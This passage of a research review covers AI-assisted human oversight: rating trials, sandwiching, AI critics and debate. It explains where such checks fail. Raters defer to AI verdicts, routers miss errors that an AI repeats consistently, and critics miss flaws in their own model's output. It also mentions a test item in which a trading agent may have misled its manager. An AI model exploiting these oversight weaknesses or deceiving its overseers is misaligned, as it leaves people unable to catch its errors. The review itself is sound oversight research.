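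Experience may also have two effects that cancel out, because an experienced reader may reject more bad advice but also more good advice, as the tutors did when judging praise. The net benefit then depends on how often the AI is right. In the chest X-ray data, radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points when the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference, and got worse by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. Such large errors were rare, so a group of readers could resist them well and still show little extra benefit on average.

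### What carries over to rating AI outputs

Measuring raters separately on correct and wrong advice should be as useful for evaluating AI outputs as it is in medicine, but the differences are less likely to be the same size. The AI was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms and in half of the written breast-imaging cases, and raters may check a more reliable assistant less closely.

Reading a scan also takes perceptual skill, which a junior reader can't get by looking up a source. Someone rating a chatbot's factual claim may be able to check the source, so subject experience could matter less. The citation experiment is closer to this kind of rating, because the doctors had to decide whether a passage supported a language model's answer. They had difficulty, which suggests that having sources isn't enough to make checking reliable, even for people who know the field.

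The novices may differ more than the tasks do. An early-stage radiology resident has a medical degree, while a layperson rating medical answers has far less knowledge to help them recognize bad advice. Residents' errors when the advice is wrong could therefore understate laypeople's, although laypeople might also be more willing to defer to an AI that is usually right.

Rating AI outputs also adds a source of error that reader studies lack. A rater may use a language model to check an answer written by that model or a similar one, and the assistant may repeat the answer's mistake. It is then most likely to approve the answer when the rater most needs a warning. In reader studies, the scan does not come from the model that advises the doctor. Studies with planted errors can show how people respond to bad advice, but not how often these shared mistakes would occur.

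## Large rating trials of AI-assisted oversight

The two large trials of AI-assisted oversight hired members of the public through Prolific rather than domain experts, so they can't measure the gap between experts and novices. They do show how an assistant changes raters' mistakes, and one also shows how the assistant's value changes as raters get better at the task.

Jain and colleagues ran the first trial, on fact-checking, at Google DeepMind. Shi and colleagues collected the data for the second, on a mix of safety-related tasks, in July and August 2026. The two teams overlap, and Rishub Jain was a lead author of both papers. By the second, he had moved to Sampura Research, a nonprofit. According to its launch post, *Sampura Research Human AI Complementarity for Alignment*, former DeepMind researchers founded it to continue this work. Because of the overlap, agreement between the trials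 is weaker support than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

The raters in the DeepMind trial checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. They could search the web. The researchers counted a response of "can't confidently assess" as wrong. Individual raters matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and the fact-checking AI, built on the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched it 87.7% of the time. A majority vote of raters was more accurate than individual raters but less accurate than the AI. The paper gives the vote's accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another.

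Raters could still improve on the AI because its confidence score predicted its errors fairly well. Jain and colleagues used hybridisation, keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise taking the majority vote of raters who had not seen the AI's work. The counts below are derived from the published percentages.

- The AI's confidence was above 0.62 for 1,638 sentences, and it was right about roughly 1,513 of them (92%).
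- For the other 280 sentences, the AI was right about only 169 (60.5%).
- The raters' majority vote was right about 200 of those 280 (71.3%).
- Combining the AI's verdicts on the 1,638 with the raters' votes on the 280 gives 1,713 correct answers, or 89.3%.

The raters added 31 correct answers, all on the 15% of sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest. If the raters had judged every sentence, the total score would have been lower than the AI's alone.

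The researchers then gave raters the AI's search results and selected quotations for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The majority vote was correct on 84.5% of them, which raised the combined score to 91.3%.

Practice probably explains part of that last gain. To get enough votes per sentence, the researchers opened the evidence-assisted round to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided votes came from the first round. When practised raters later worked without help, the combined score was 90.3%, even with fewer votes per sentence. About half of the two-point gain could therefore have come from experience instead of evidence. The researchers also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is.

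### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues compared displays by splitting raters into ten groups, each of which saw a different version of the assistant or none at all. The groups averaged 72 people, who each rated about 36 sentences. The table shows individual accuracy, in percent, on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| Display | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
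| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |

The 45% comes from applying the earlier formula for assisted accuracy to the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

Showing raters only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but the correction rate fell by about 16 points. Over all 280 sentences, showing all three was not significantly better than no assistance.

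Showing raters a confidence figure did not eliminate the over-reliance. Raters who saw it alongside the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 84% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, both they and raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence figure did significantly worse than unaided raters. Search results without selected quotations and the display with two opposing arguments made little difference either way.

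Quotations may have remained useful when the AI was wrong because the AI can find a good source and then misread it. Raters can draw the right conclusion from the source themselves, but also showing them the AI's reasoning gives them an argument for the wrong one. Raters spent much longer on each sentence when they had evidence than when they had no help, possibly because they followed the links.

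The case for evidence-only displays is promising but not conclusive. The overall improvement was significant at p = 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. Evidence alone was significantly better than only two of the other eight displays. The finding of no harm when the AI was wrong is also imprecise. Judging by the standard errors for the other displays, the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 11.

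The ranking also applies only to sentences the AI was unsure about. Some fuller displays did better than evidence alone when the AI was more confident, as expected if its verdicts are usually right in those cases. A company that shows its assistant to raters on every item might therefore prefer a different display from a company that sends raters only the hard cases.

A bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from relying too much on the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdict. In a further set of groups, raters who got at least 80% of their answers right earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, with or without assistance. On sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters offered the bonus were right 67.1% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it, so they seem to have tried harder on difficult items. Among raters offered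 the bonus, seeing only the evidence no longer had a significant advantage over no assistance (72.4% compared with 68.9%).

### When raters had practised

The researchers invited the whole pool back for a later wave. Unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard sentences, they scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% when the researchers tested the displays.

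Evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Without the confidence figure, the drop was not significant.

The 70.0% is almost the same as the 69.8% that less practised raters had scored with the AI's reasoning and verdict. Without assistance, raters in the two waves were about seven points apart. With the AI's verdict, that gap nearly disappeared because the weaker group did slightly better and the stronger group did worse. The comparison is loose, since only one display included a confidence figure, but it illustrates how assistance could close a gap between groups without improving anyone's skill.

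Jain and colleagues describe the change between waves as raters improving with practice, but they did not report whether the same individuals improved, so selection could also have contributed. People who find a task confusing or poorly paid for the effort are often the first to stop doing it. If half the original pool was right 67% of the time and the other half 83%, the average would be 75%. If only the better half came back, the average would rise to 83% even if nobody had learned anything.

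Selection on that scale would have been severe. The test of the displays used ten groups of about 80 active raters, or about 800 in total, and the later experiments averaged 471 people each, so a large share of the pool probably returned. Memory of particular sentences can't explain much of the rise either, because a typical rater had judged only about 36 of the 611 sentences in the earlier test. Learning is a more natural explanation for at least part of it. The researchers mention that raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, so some of the learning may have happened there.

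Whether the raters in the later wave had learned or were better to begin with matters to a company deciding whether to train its raters or screen them. It matters less for judging the assistant, because the aided and unaided raters in that wave came from the same pool. In either case, evidence did not measurably help them, and the full display hurt them. However, many had probably seen the assistant's evidence in earlier rounds. If they had picked up its way of searching, the unaided scores would include some of the assistant's benefit.

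Checking 60 assorted sentences may teach a rater to open the original source or to read the rating instructions more carefully, but it won't give them expertise in a subject such as cardiology.

### Candidate answers and subtasks

The DeepMind trial covered a single task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) examined whether the trial's results applied more widely by testing over 420 lay raters on 1,886 questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues developed two forms of assistance, which Shi and colleagues then adapted for safety tasks.

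In the first, called top-N assistance, the AI lists its most likely answers with a short argument for each, and the rater picks one or writes another. The alternatives are meant to help the rater notice when the AI's top answer is wrong. Xu and colleagues listed two answers and found that people fixated on the first one. Shi and colleagues therefore listed up to three in random order and hid the AI's confidence in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate answers.

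In the second, iterative subtask delegation, the AI breaks a question into smaller ones. It answers those it is confident about, which the rater can edit, and leaves the rest for the rater to fill in. It then either breaks the unresolved parts down further or combines everything into a final answer for the rater to review. The earlier version did not help at all with deception. If a chatbot behaved suspiciously while discussing gardening, the subtasks were about gardening rather than the suspicious behavior. The newer version states the overall question and explains how each subtask relates to it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these subtasks.

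Shi and colleagues used 3,957 items from eight collections. Depending on the item, raters judged whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse it, whether an AI agent's report to its manager was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, three per item without help and three with each form of assistance. The committee's answer was the one with the most votes. The researchers excluded collections on which their screening model scored 70% or more, which left plenty of AI errors to correct.

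The table gives the committees' accuracy in percent. The rows for items the model got right follow from the paper's other figures.

| | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers, all items | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Items Sonnet got right | 76 | 84 |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7 | 20.6 |
| Subtasks, all items | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Items Gemini got right | 78 | 89 |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2 | 21.8 |

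Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unaided committees answered roughly 500 of those correctly, but committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers got only about 280 right. This difference is easy to miss in overall accuracy, which was less than a percentage point lower for the committees that saw the answers.

The subtask committees scored about one point higher than Gemini's 63.4% and two points higher than unaided committees, so that form of help was mildly beneficial on average. They still scored slightly below the 65.3% that Sonnet scored alone.

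Correction rates also fell among individual raters. When the researchers gave each collection equal weight, individual accuracy on the models' errors fell by 12.6 points with candidate answers and 10.8 points with subtasks. Committee accuracy fell further, by 16.1 and 14.4 points. The averages aren't strictly comparable, but the larger fall for committees is consistent with assistance leading people towards the same mistakes.

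Unaided committees approved 10.3% of the detailed plans that a robot should have refused. They approved 18.8% with candidate answers and 15.1% with subtasks. Accuracy on safe plans improved, but this is usually a bad tradeoff for a safety check, since refusing to slice a potato does less damage than agreeing to start a fire.

### How the assistants misled people

When the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong, raters seldom chose a correct alternative. Among those who picked a listed answer, only 11% chose the right one on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Raters did not know which answer the AI had ranked first, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. The argument for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the questions may have misled both the raters and the AI.

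One deception item involved a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager about the tips but said it had not acted on them directly. The reference answer was "not deceptive", because the message disclosed the tips' role. All three unaided raters agreed. All three raters with candidate answers read an argument that the agent had tried to obscure its reasons, accepted it, and chose "deceptive", though they were less confident on average than the unaided raters. The reference label is open to dispute, as are several others in the collection.

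Subtasks were supposed to direct people's effort to the parts where the AI was unsure. On questions about cultural knowledge, however, the AI filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer. Raters mostly reviewed the AI's work, much as they would if given a verdict and an explanation.

Assistance could also lead people to different wrong answers. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was 24 years after a certain musician's and 60 years after a certain producer's. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the subtask display didn't show it. Each of three raters got a different chain of subtasks, starting from a different producer, and each arrived at a different wrong director. One of them had the correct name on the screen early on but reasoned their way to another.

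The comparison with each model's errors is also limited because Shi and colleagues scored raters against the answers that Sonnet and Gemini gave when working alone, which were not always the answers that the assistants suggested. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. This probably explains much of the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions when raters saw candidate answers. It also means that the correction rate can fall for reasons other than raters copying the AI's errors.

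### Why the comparison is only observational

Shi and colleagues caution that assistance may not have caused the differences between conditions. They ran each condition as a separate Prolific study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. People in the unaided study may have differed from those in the others.

The result on unsafe plans is especially vulnerable to this. Only 11 people rated the robot plans without help, compared with 21 who had candidate answers and 43 who had subtasks. Since each condition needed 1,920 ratings, the unaided raters judged about 175 plans each, compared with about 91 for those with candidate answers and 45 for those with subtasks. A few unusually careful people could have raised the unaided score. The unaided raters also had far more practice, which mattered a lot in the DeepMind trial.

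Two data-processing errors also nearly distorted the comparison. An early version of the analysis included leftover ratings that gave the unaided committees about seven votes per factual question instead of three, which made the committees look better. The other error was discarding a quarter of the unaided answers to the cultural questions because people had typed them in the wrong format, which made the subtask display look better. The researchers fixed both errors and report them as a warning to others.

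Still, chance differences between groups are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Both forms of assistance raised accuracy where the corresponding model was right and lowered it where the model was wrong, whereas a group of generally weaker raters would have done worse in both cases. The DeepMind trial, which drew separate groups from one pool, found the same pattern with verdicts and reasoning. Xu and colleagues found a milder version on the items where the AI was least confident. Showing its top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

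### Choosing between human and AI answers

Unaided committees and Sonnet had similar scores but made different mistakes. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A perfect router, which picked the correct answer whenever either had it, would have scored 78.0%. When committees saw candidate answers, the share of items that only they got right fell to about 7%, which would lower the router's score to about 72%.

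No router came close to perfect routing. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of collection, confidence measure, adjustment method and human-AI pairing. For each, they used the rule that did best on the test items, which favors routing, but the average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Pairing Sonnet with unaided people gave one of the better overall results, raising accuracy on the held-out items from 67.0% to 68.0%, while a perfect router would have reached 79.1%. Xu and colleagues had found a similarly small gain of 0.4 points, in a study they describe as too small to detect an effect of that size.

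Routing failed mainly because the AI's confidence did not reliably predict its errors. When a correct and an incorrect answer from Sonnet were paired at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters was an even weaker signal, at 64%. Researchers can rescale confidence figures so that answers marked "80%" are right 80% of the time, but this does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Internal measures from a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, did not consistently help either.

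The problem was worst on safety and deception tasks. Three routers, one based on consistency between repeated answers and two on the content of the question, all missed the same 59% or so of useful human corrections on these tasks. On the other collections, they jointly missed only 3% to 4%. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time, and a system that calls in people only when the AI is unsure will miss such errors. On unsafe robot plans, 39 correct human judgements went unused because Sonnet's answers were unanimous.

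Assistance made it harder to benefit from routing. The router already used the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so making people better at agreeing with a correct model added little. After routing, candidate answers still lowered scores by 7.2 points on items where the model was wrong. Subtasks lowered them by 1.7 points, which could be chance. People who used subtasks also reported more confidence, which led the router to choose their answers more often.

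The DeepMind trial may therefore have succeeded because its scope was narrow. It had one task, an AI trained for that task, and a confidence figure that tracked accuracy well. A company that checks many similar factual claims might be able to reproduce those conditions, but one that monitors AI agents for deception probably couldn't yet.

### What a verdict might do to a skilled rater

Neither trial tested experts, but a verdict would probably help skilled raters less than unskilled ones. Skilled raters make fewer mistakes that a verdict could correct, and they start with more correct answers that a wrong verdict could lead them to change.

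The DeepMind figures give a rough idea of the size of this effect. On the hard sentences, the AI's reasoning and verdict appear to have won over about 51% of the raters who would have been wrong when the AI was right, and about 27% of those who would have been right when it was wrong. These two shares are h and f in the earlier model of advice-taking. If a rater's unaided accuracy, u, is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, that model gives:

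Change in accuracy = a·(1 − u)·h − (1 − a)·u·f

With a = 0.605, a novice who is right 60% of the time gains 12.3 points and loses 6.4, and so ends at about 66%. An expert who is right 90% of the time gains 3.1 points and loses 9.6, and so ends at about 83%. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 18, and more than half of the narrowing comes from the expert getting worse. The break-even point is an unaided accuracy of about 74%. The practised raters had an unaided accuracy of 74.1%, so their accuracy should have stayed almost the same, but it fell four points with the full display. The calculation may therefore overstate how much verdicts help.

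An expert might resist bad advice better than the lay raters did, as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment. But her resistance would have to be strong for the verdict to improve her score on these sentences. If she accepted only 10% of the bad advice and half of the good, she would still score half a point lower than she would unaided.

The result changes when the AI is usually right. Over the whole set of sentences, where the AI was 87.7% accurate, the same acceptance rates would raise the 90% expert's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and only raters above about 93% would become less accurate. The AI's verdict is most likely to lower an expert's accuracy when a company gives her only the cases that are difficult for the AI, which is the most obvious way to save expert time.

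The safety task results broadly fit this account. Assistance raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently, where unaided people did far worse than either model. It lowered accuracy on unsafe plans, which people were already good at spotting. Lay raters were in effect the skilled party on those plans, since they corrected many more of Sonnet's mistakes than it did of theirs.

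Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, offer a theoretical reason to expect the same of experts. Their model splits the effect of AI advice into the information it adds to what the person already knows and the distortion from using it badly. One distortion is correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's view as independent confirmation even though it rests on evidence they have already considered. A specialist who has read the same guidelines as the AI learns little from its verdict, but it may still make her more certain or lead her to doubt a correct answer.

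Results could differ for experts if they know things the AI does not and can tell when those things matter. Xu and colleagues warn that their results could be very different with expert raters, particularly on graduate-level science questions, where lay raters had little knowledge of their own to check the AI's answers against.

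## Non-experts checking a stronger model with chat, critiques and debate

Sandwiching experiments use experts only to mark the non-experts' work. The model should know more than the non-experts but less than the experts, and the non-experts must get reliable answers from it without any help from experts, including anything experts have written. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first test of it, at Anthropic.

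### Why sandwiching counts a closed gap as success

One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. People with no medical training would try to get a language model to give only sound advice, and they could not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Clinicians would then check the results. If the laypeople did as well as clinicians would have, their method would have made up for their lack of medical knowledge.

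The clinicians only check whether the method worked. Nobody could check this for a system that knew more than every specialist, so Bowman and colleagues want a method that people can apply correctly on the first attempt.

Because sandwiching never gives the experts the model, it can't show whether they would still do better than the novices with the same help.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

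Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from two datasets. MMLU consists mostly of high-school, university and professional exam questions, while QuALITY tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Reading one of these stories normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes to answer, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages.

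Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting freely with an Anthropic model, which today's models have long surpassed, and then answered 100 different questions alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
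| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without it. They closed 55% of the gap to estimated expert performance on exam questions and 63% on stories. However, no experts took part. The expert score for the exam questions was an earlier team's guess at how a committee of experts would do, and the one for the stories came from people with no time limit.

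The researchers also left out one person from each task who had scored far higher than the rest without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Both had beaten the model, so they no longer counted as novices for sandwiching. Excluding them was reasonable given the design, but it removed the only two people who might have given some indication of how the model affects skilled users. The table therefore covers four people per task.

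### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Participants reported asking the model for definitions before asking for an answer, testing each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the chat to see whether the model would contradict itself. If these techniques produced the gains, people might be able to use them on stronger models.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gain on exam questions, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others.

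A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose a participant either knows the answer or guesses among the four options. A score of 57.2% then means that she knows about 43% of the answers. If she defers to the model on the other 57%, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those, her score is:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard, in which case deferring would explain only part of the gain. On the stories, the same calculation predicts 72.0%, almost five points below the actual score, so something else probably helped. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text, which let them check its answers without knowing anything beforehand.

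Recchia and colleagues also went through the original chat records. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with the wrong one. They did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, but not on the story questions. The pattern fits the idea that people were right mainly when they already knew the answer. Questioning the model may still have helped, because people naturally ask more about harder questions and might have done even worse on those without asking.

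The strategy stops working as models improve. A person who follows it corrects the model only where she already knows the answer. As models learn more of what laypeople know, a growing share of their remaining errors are on questions she can't answer either. Her correction rate drops towards zero, and her score approaches the model's.

### When online research makes people more confident in wrong answers

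Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that laypeople could rarely answer alone. In the preliminary one, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-option questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it did significantly worse, at 69%. Another group also read an AI-written argument for each option. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

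The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants:

- estimated the probability that each of two answers was right
- read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most but not all of the time
- revised their estimate
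- researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using generative AI
- gave a final estimate

Half of them also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research into its own answer.

GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants checking its answers scored 73% with GPT-4's research questions and 74% without them, so both groups did slightly worse than GPT-4 despite roughly 16 hours of research per person. The 95% interval for the effect of the research questions runs from about three points worse to one point better, so the experiment rules out a benefit of any practical size.

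Research helped participants somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. Several participants said they took finding nothing to contradict the answer as support for it. That is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know where a contradiction would appear. A layperson may have read the wrong pages, so finding no objection tells them less than it would tell a lawyer who had checked the relevant exceptions.

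The research questions could have helped with this, but most were not useful. Specialists judged that only 39% of the questions GPT-4 wrote for its 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was 55% even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, which suggests that a model that makes a mistake may also be bad at directing people to it.

Medical, legal and language experience made no significant difference to the probability participants gave the correct answers. This is weak evidence about expertise, because the analysis estimated a single effect of medical experience across all the questions, including those on law and Lojban. If medical experience helped only with surgery questions, that estimate would have diluted the effect. The analysis also didn't test whether experienced people responded differently to the AI. Recchia and colleagues say the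 bias might be weaker with expert judges.

### AI critics and the invented-bug problem

With an AI critic, unlike in a chat, the person doesn't have to think of what might be wrong, but must still judge whether each flaw the critic lists is real.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained such a critic, a now-obsolete version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT, to review code written by ChatGPT. To train and test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, which produced a list of known errors. The contractors were supposed to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least one time in three.

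Other contractors from the same pool reviewed the code by hand. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The researchers think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They think gaps in knowledge, such as not knowing a particular Python library, mattered less, and the difficulty of the bugs mattered least.

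CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial things much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues therefore tested contractors who started from its comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. The results on ChatGPT's own bugs were:

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | High | Most |
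| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as high as CriticGPT alone | In between |

The contractors improved CriticGPT's reviews by removing some of the false problems it reported, not by helping it find more real ones. They deleted comments more often than they added them. Recognizing a false problem takes knowledge of programming, so someone without it might have left every invented bug in the review. The study did not compare contractors by experience, so it can't show how much this filtering depended on skill.

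The researchers also tried a critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had marked "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed in 24% of cases that it deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic clearly directed attention to doubtful answers, but the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, so the difference doesn't measure how much a critique helps a rater on the same answer. Some raters may also have accepted complaints that were wrong.

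### Code review by experience

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how reviewers use an AI's comments. They had 29 professional developers review small programs containing 48 planted problems. Some worked alone and others started from a review by GPT-4. A further set of reviews started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers wrote but presented as an AI's.

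Reviewers kept 89% of the problems in the reviews they were given. With or without GPT-4's review, they found a median of 50% of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of these on average, so reviewers added few of their own. Reviewers reported more problems overall when they had the AI review, but the extra ones were mostly minor, and the review did not save them time.

The developers' reviews also became more alike. Across the experiment, developers commented on 484 different lines of code when they wrote reviews from scratch, compared with 371 in the same number of reviews that started from GPT-4's. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own, to avoid steering them.

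Years of programming experience did not significantly predict whether a developer found a planted problem. The estimates are compatible with ten extra years cutting the odds by 45% or raising them by 30%, so they rule out only a large advantage from experience. All participants had at least three years' experience, and the researchers did not test whether experience changed the effect of the AI review. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a beginner would use an AI review.

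Later work provides only indirect evidence on experience. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the company WirelessCar that compared an AI assistant that reviewed the code first with one that waited for questions. Developers generally preferred the AI to go first, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preferences don't show which method caught more bugs.

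*Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (2026) compares people of different experience levels who all used AI, but for writing code, not reviewing it. Across 22,953 proposed changes, those from less experienced developers drew 4.5 times as many review comments and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. Some of the difference may be due to project maintainers being more suspicious of newcomers.

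OpenAI has since put a successor to CriticGPT into everyday use. It can read a whole project and run the code (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). The researchers tuned it to raise fewer false alarms, even though it then misses some bugs, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Inside OpenAI, developers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. The researchers call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams may treat a clean review as proof that the code is safe.

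They judge a comment's value by a formula:

Value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

The same comment from a critic can be worth more to an expert than to a novice because the expert can check it faster. Suppose a comment is right 60% of the time, saves 30 minutes if right and wastes 10 if wrong. Before subtracting the time spent checking, it saves an average of 18 − 4 = 14 minutes. An expert who can check it in five minutes gains nine, but a novice who needs 25 minutes loses 11, so she has a reason to ignore the comment or accept it unchecked. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a critic could help experts more than novices even though novices miss more flaws by themselves.

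A critic may also be weaker on the output that most needs checking. OpenAI's code reviewer and code writer use the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer consistently caught more of the known problems in human-written code than in the model's own code. This could be because the model misses the same problems when reviewing as when writing, or because the two kinds of code contain different kinds of problems.

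### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, an AI critique of that critique might make it easier. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates of similar ability, most of them full-time data annotators. One task used difficult school maths questions. The AI was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that newer ones have since surpassed.

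On their own, the annotators got 43.8% of the questions right, and the model got 63.3%. When annotators compared two of the model's solutions and chose an answer, they scored 68.8%, better than either. Adding two AI critiques of those solutions raised this to 70.3%, a gain equivalent to one question in 64. Another layer of critiques lowered it to 65.6%.

Critiques added more when the AI was a smaller Qwen model, about three points on maths and eight on an English test. Still, most of the improvement over working alone came from seeing worked solutions. Because the annotators had similar ability, the comparison between stages was cleaner, but the experiment can't show who benefits most.

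### Whether a rater has found the actual error

A rater can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. If an assisted novice says a proof fails at step two when the mistake is in step five, a study that records only "correct" or "flawed" counts his judgment as correct. His critique would still mislead anyone who used it to fix the proof or train a model.

To separate these cases, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets of long answers in which experts had confirmed the reasoning or marked the errors. They tested whether AI models and unaided human experts could judge if an answer was flawed and identify the error. The table shows the percentage of flawed answers in which each identified the error.

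| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4 | 34.4 |
| Arguments about whether code works | 76.8 | 59.6 |
| Arguments with the right verdict on code but faulty reasoning | 40.1 | 26.4 |
| Sentences about surgery | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| Sentences about Lojban | 86.6 | 86.7 |

The medical result is a problem for sandwiching, which assumes that experts can reliably check the model. A single clinician found the reference error only about a third of the time, while the best model found it four times out of five. A group of clinicians would probably have done better, as the majority of three did on surgery. The scoring may also have been harsh, because a reviewer could notice a real error other than the reference one. An AI model decided whether two descriptions of an error matched, which might have favoured answers written in an AI's style.

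The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Both models and programmers tended to miss the mistake, perhaps because a correct conclusion makes people less suspicious of the steps leading to it. Experts also often disagreed about what was wrong, so the low scores partly reflect unclear cases. Raters who use AI critics could have the same trouble when a critic correctly marks an answer wrong but gives a bad reason.

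The datasets' lists of confirmed errors also let researchers count how many real flaws an assisted rater names and how many false ones she repeats. Some of the errors are artificial, however, and a model trying to deceive its reviewers might make different ones.

### Debate before a lay judge

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Its advocates hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still tell which side is right. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

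Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), reports that debate beat consultancy in that situation, but that short debates did not help judges in early experiments with similar reading questions. A hidden text gives debaters something concrete to quote. However, hiding a text is a poor substitute for a real gap in expertise, because a judge can usually understand the right passage once they read it, while a layperson may not understand the right line of a proof.

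*Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, describes earlier work on consultancy in which judges agreed with AI consultants more often as the consultants got better at arguing, and became less accurate as a result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessing disputed factual claims reached 70.1% accuracy after debates, which was higher than their accuracy with consultancy.

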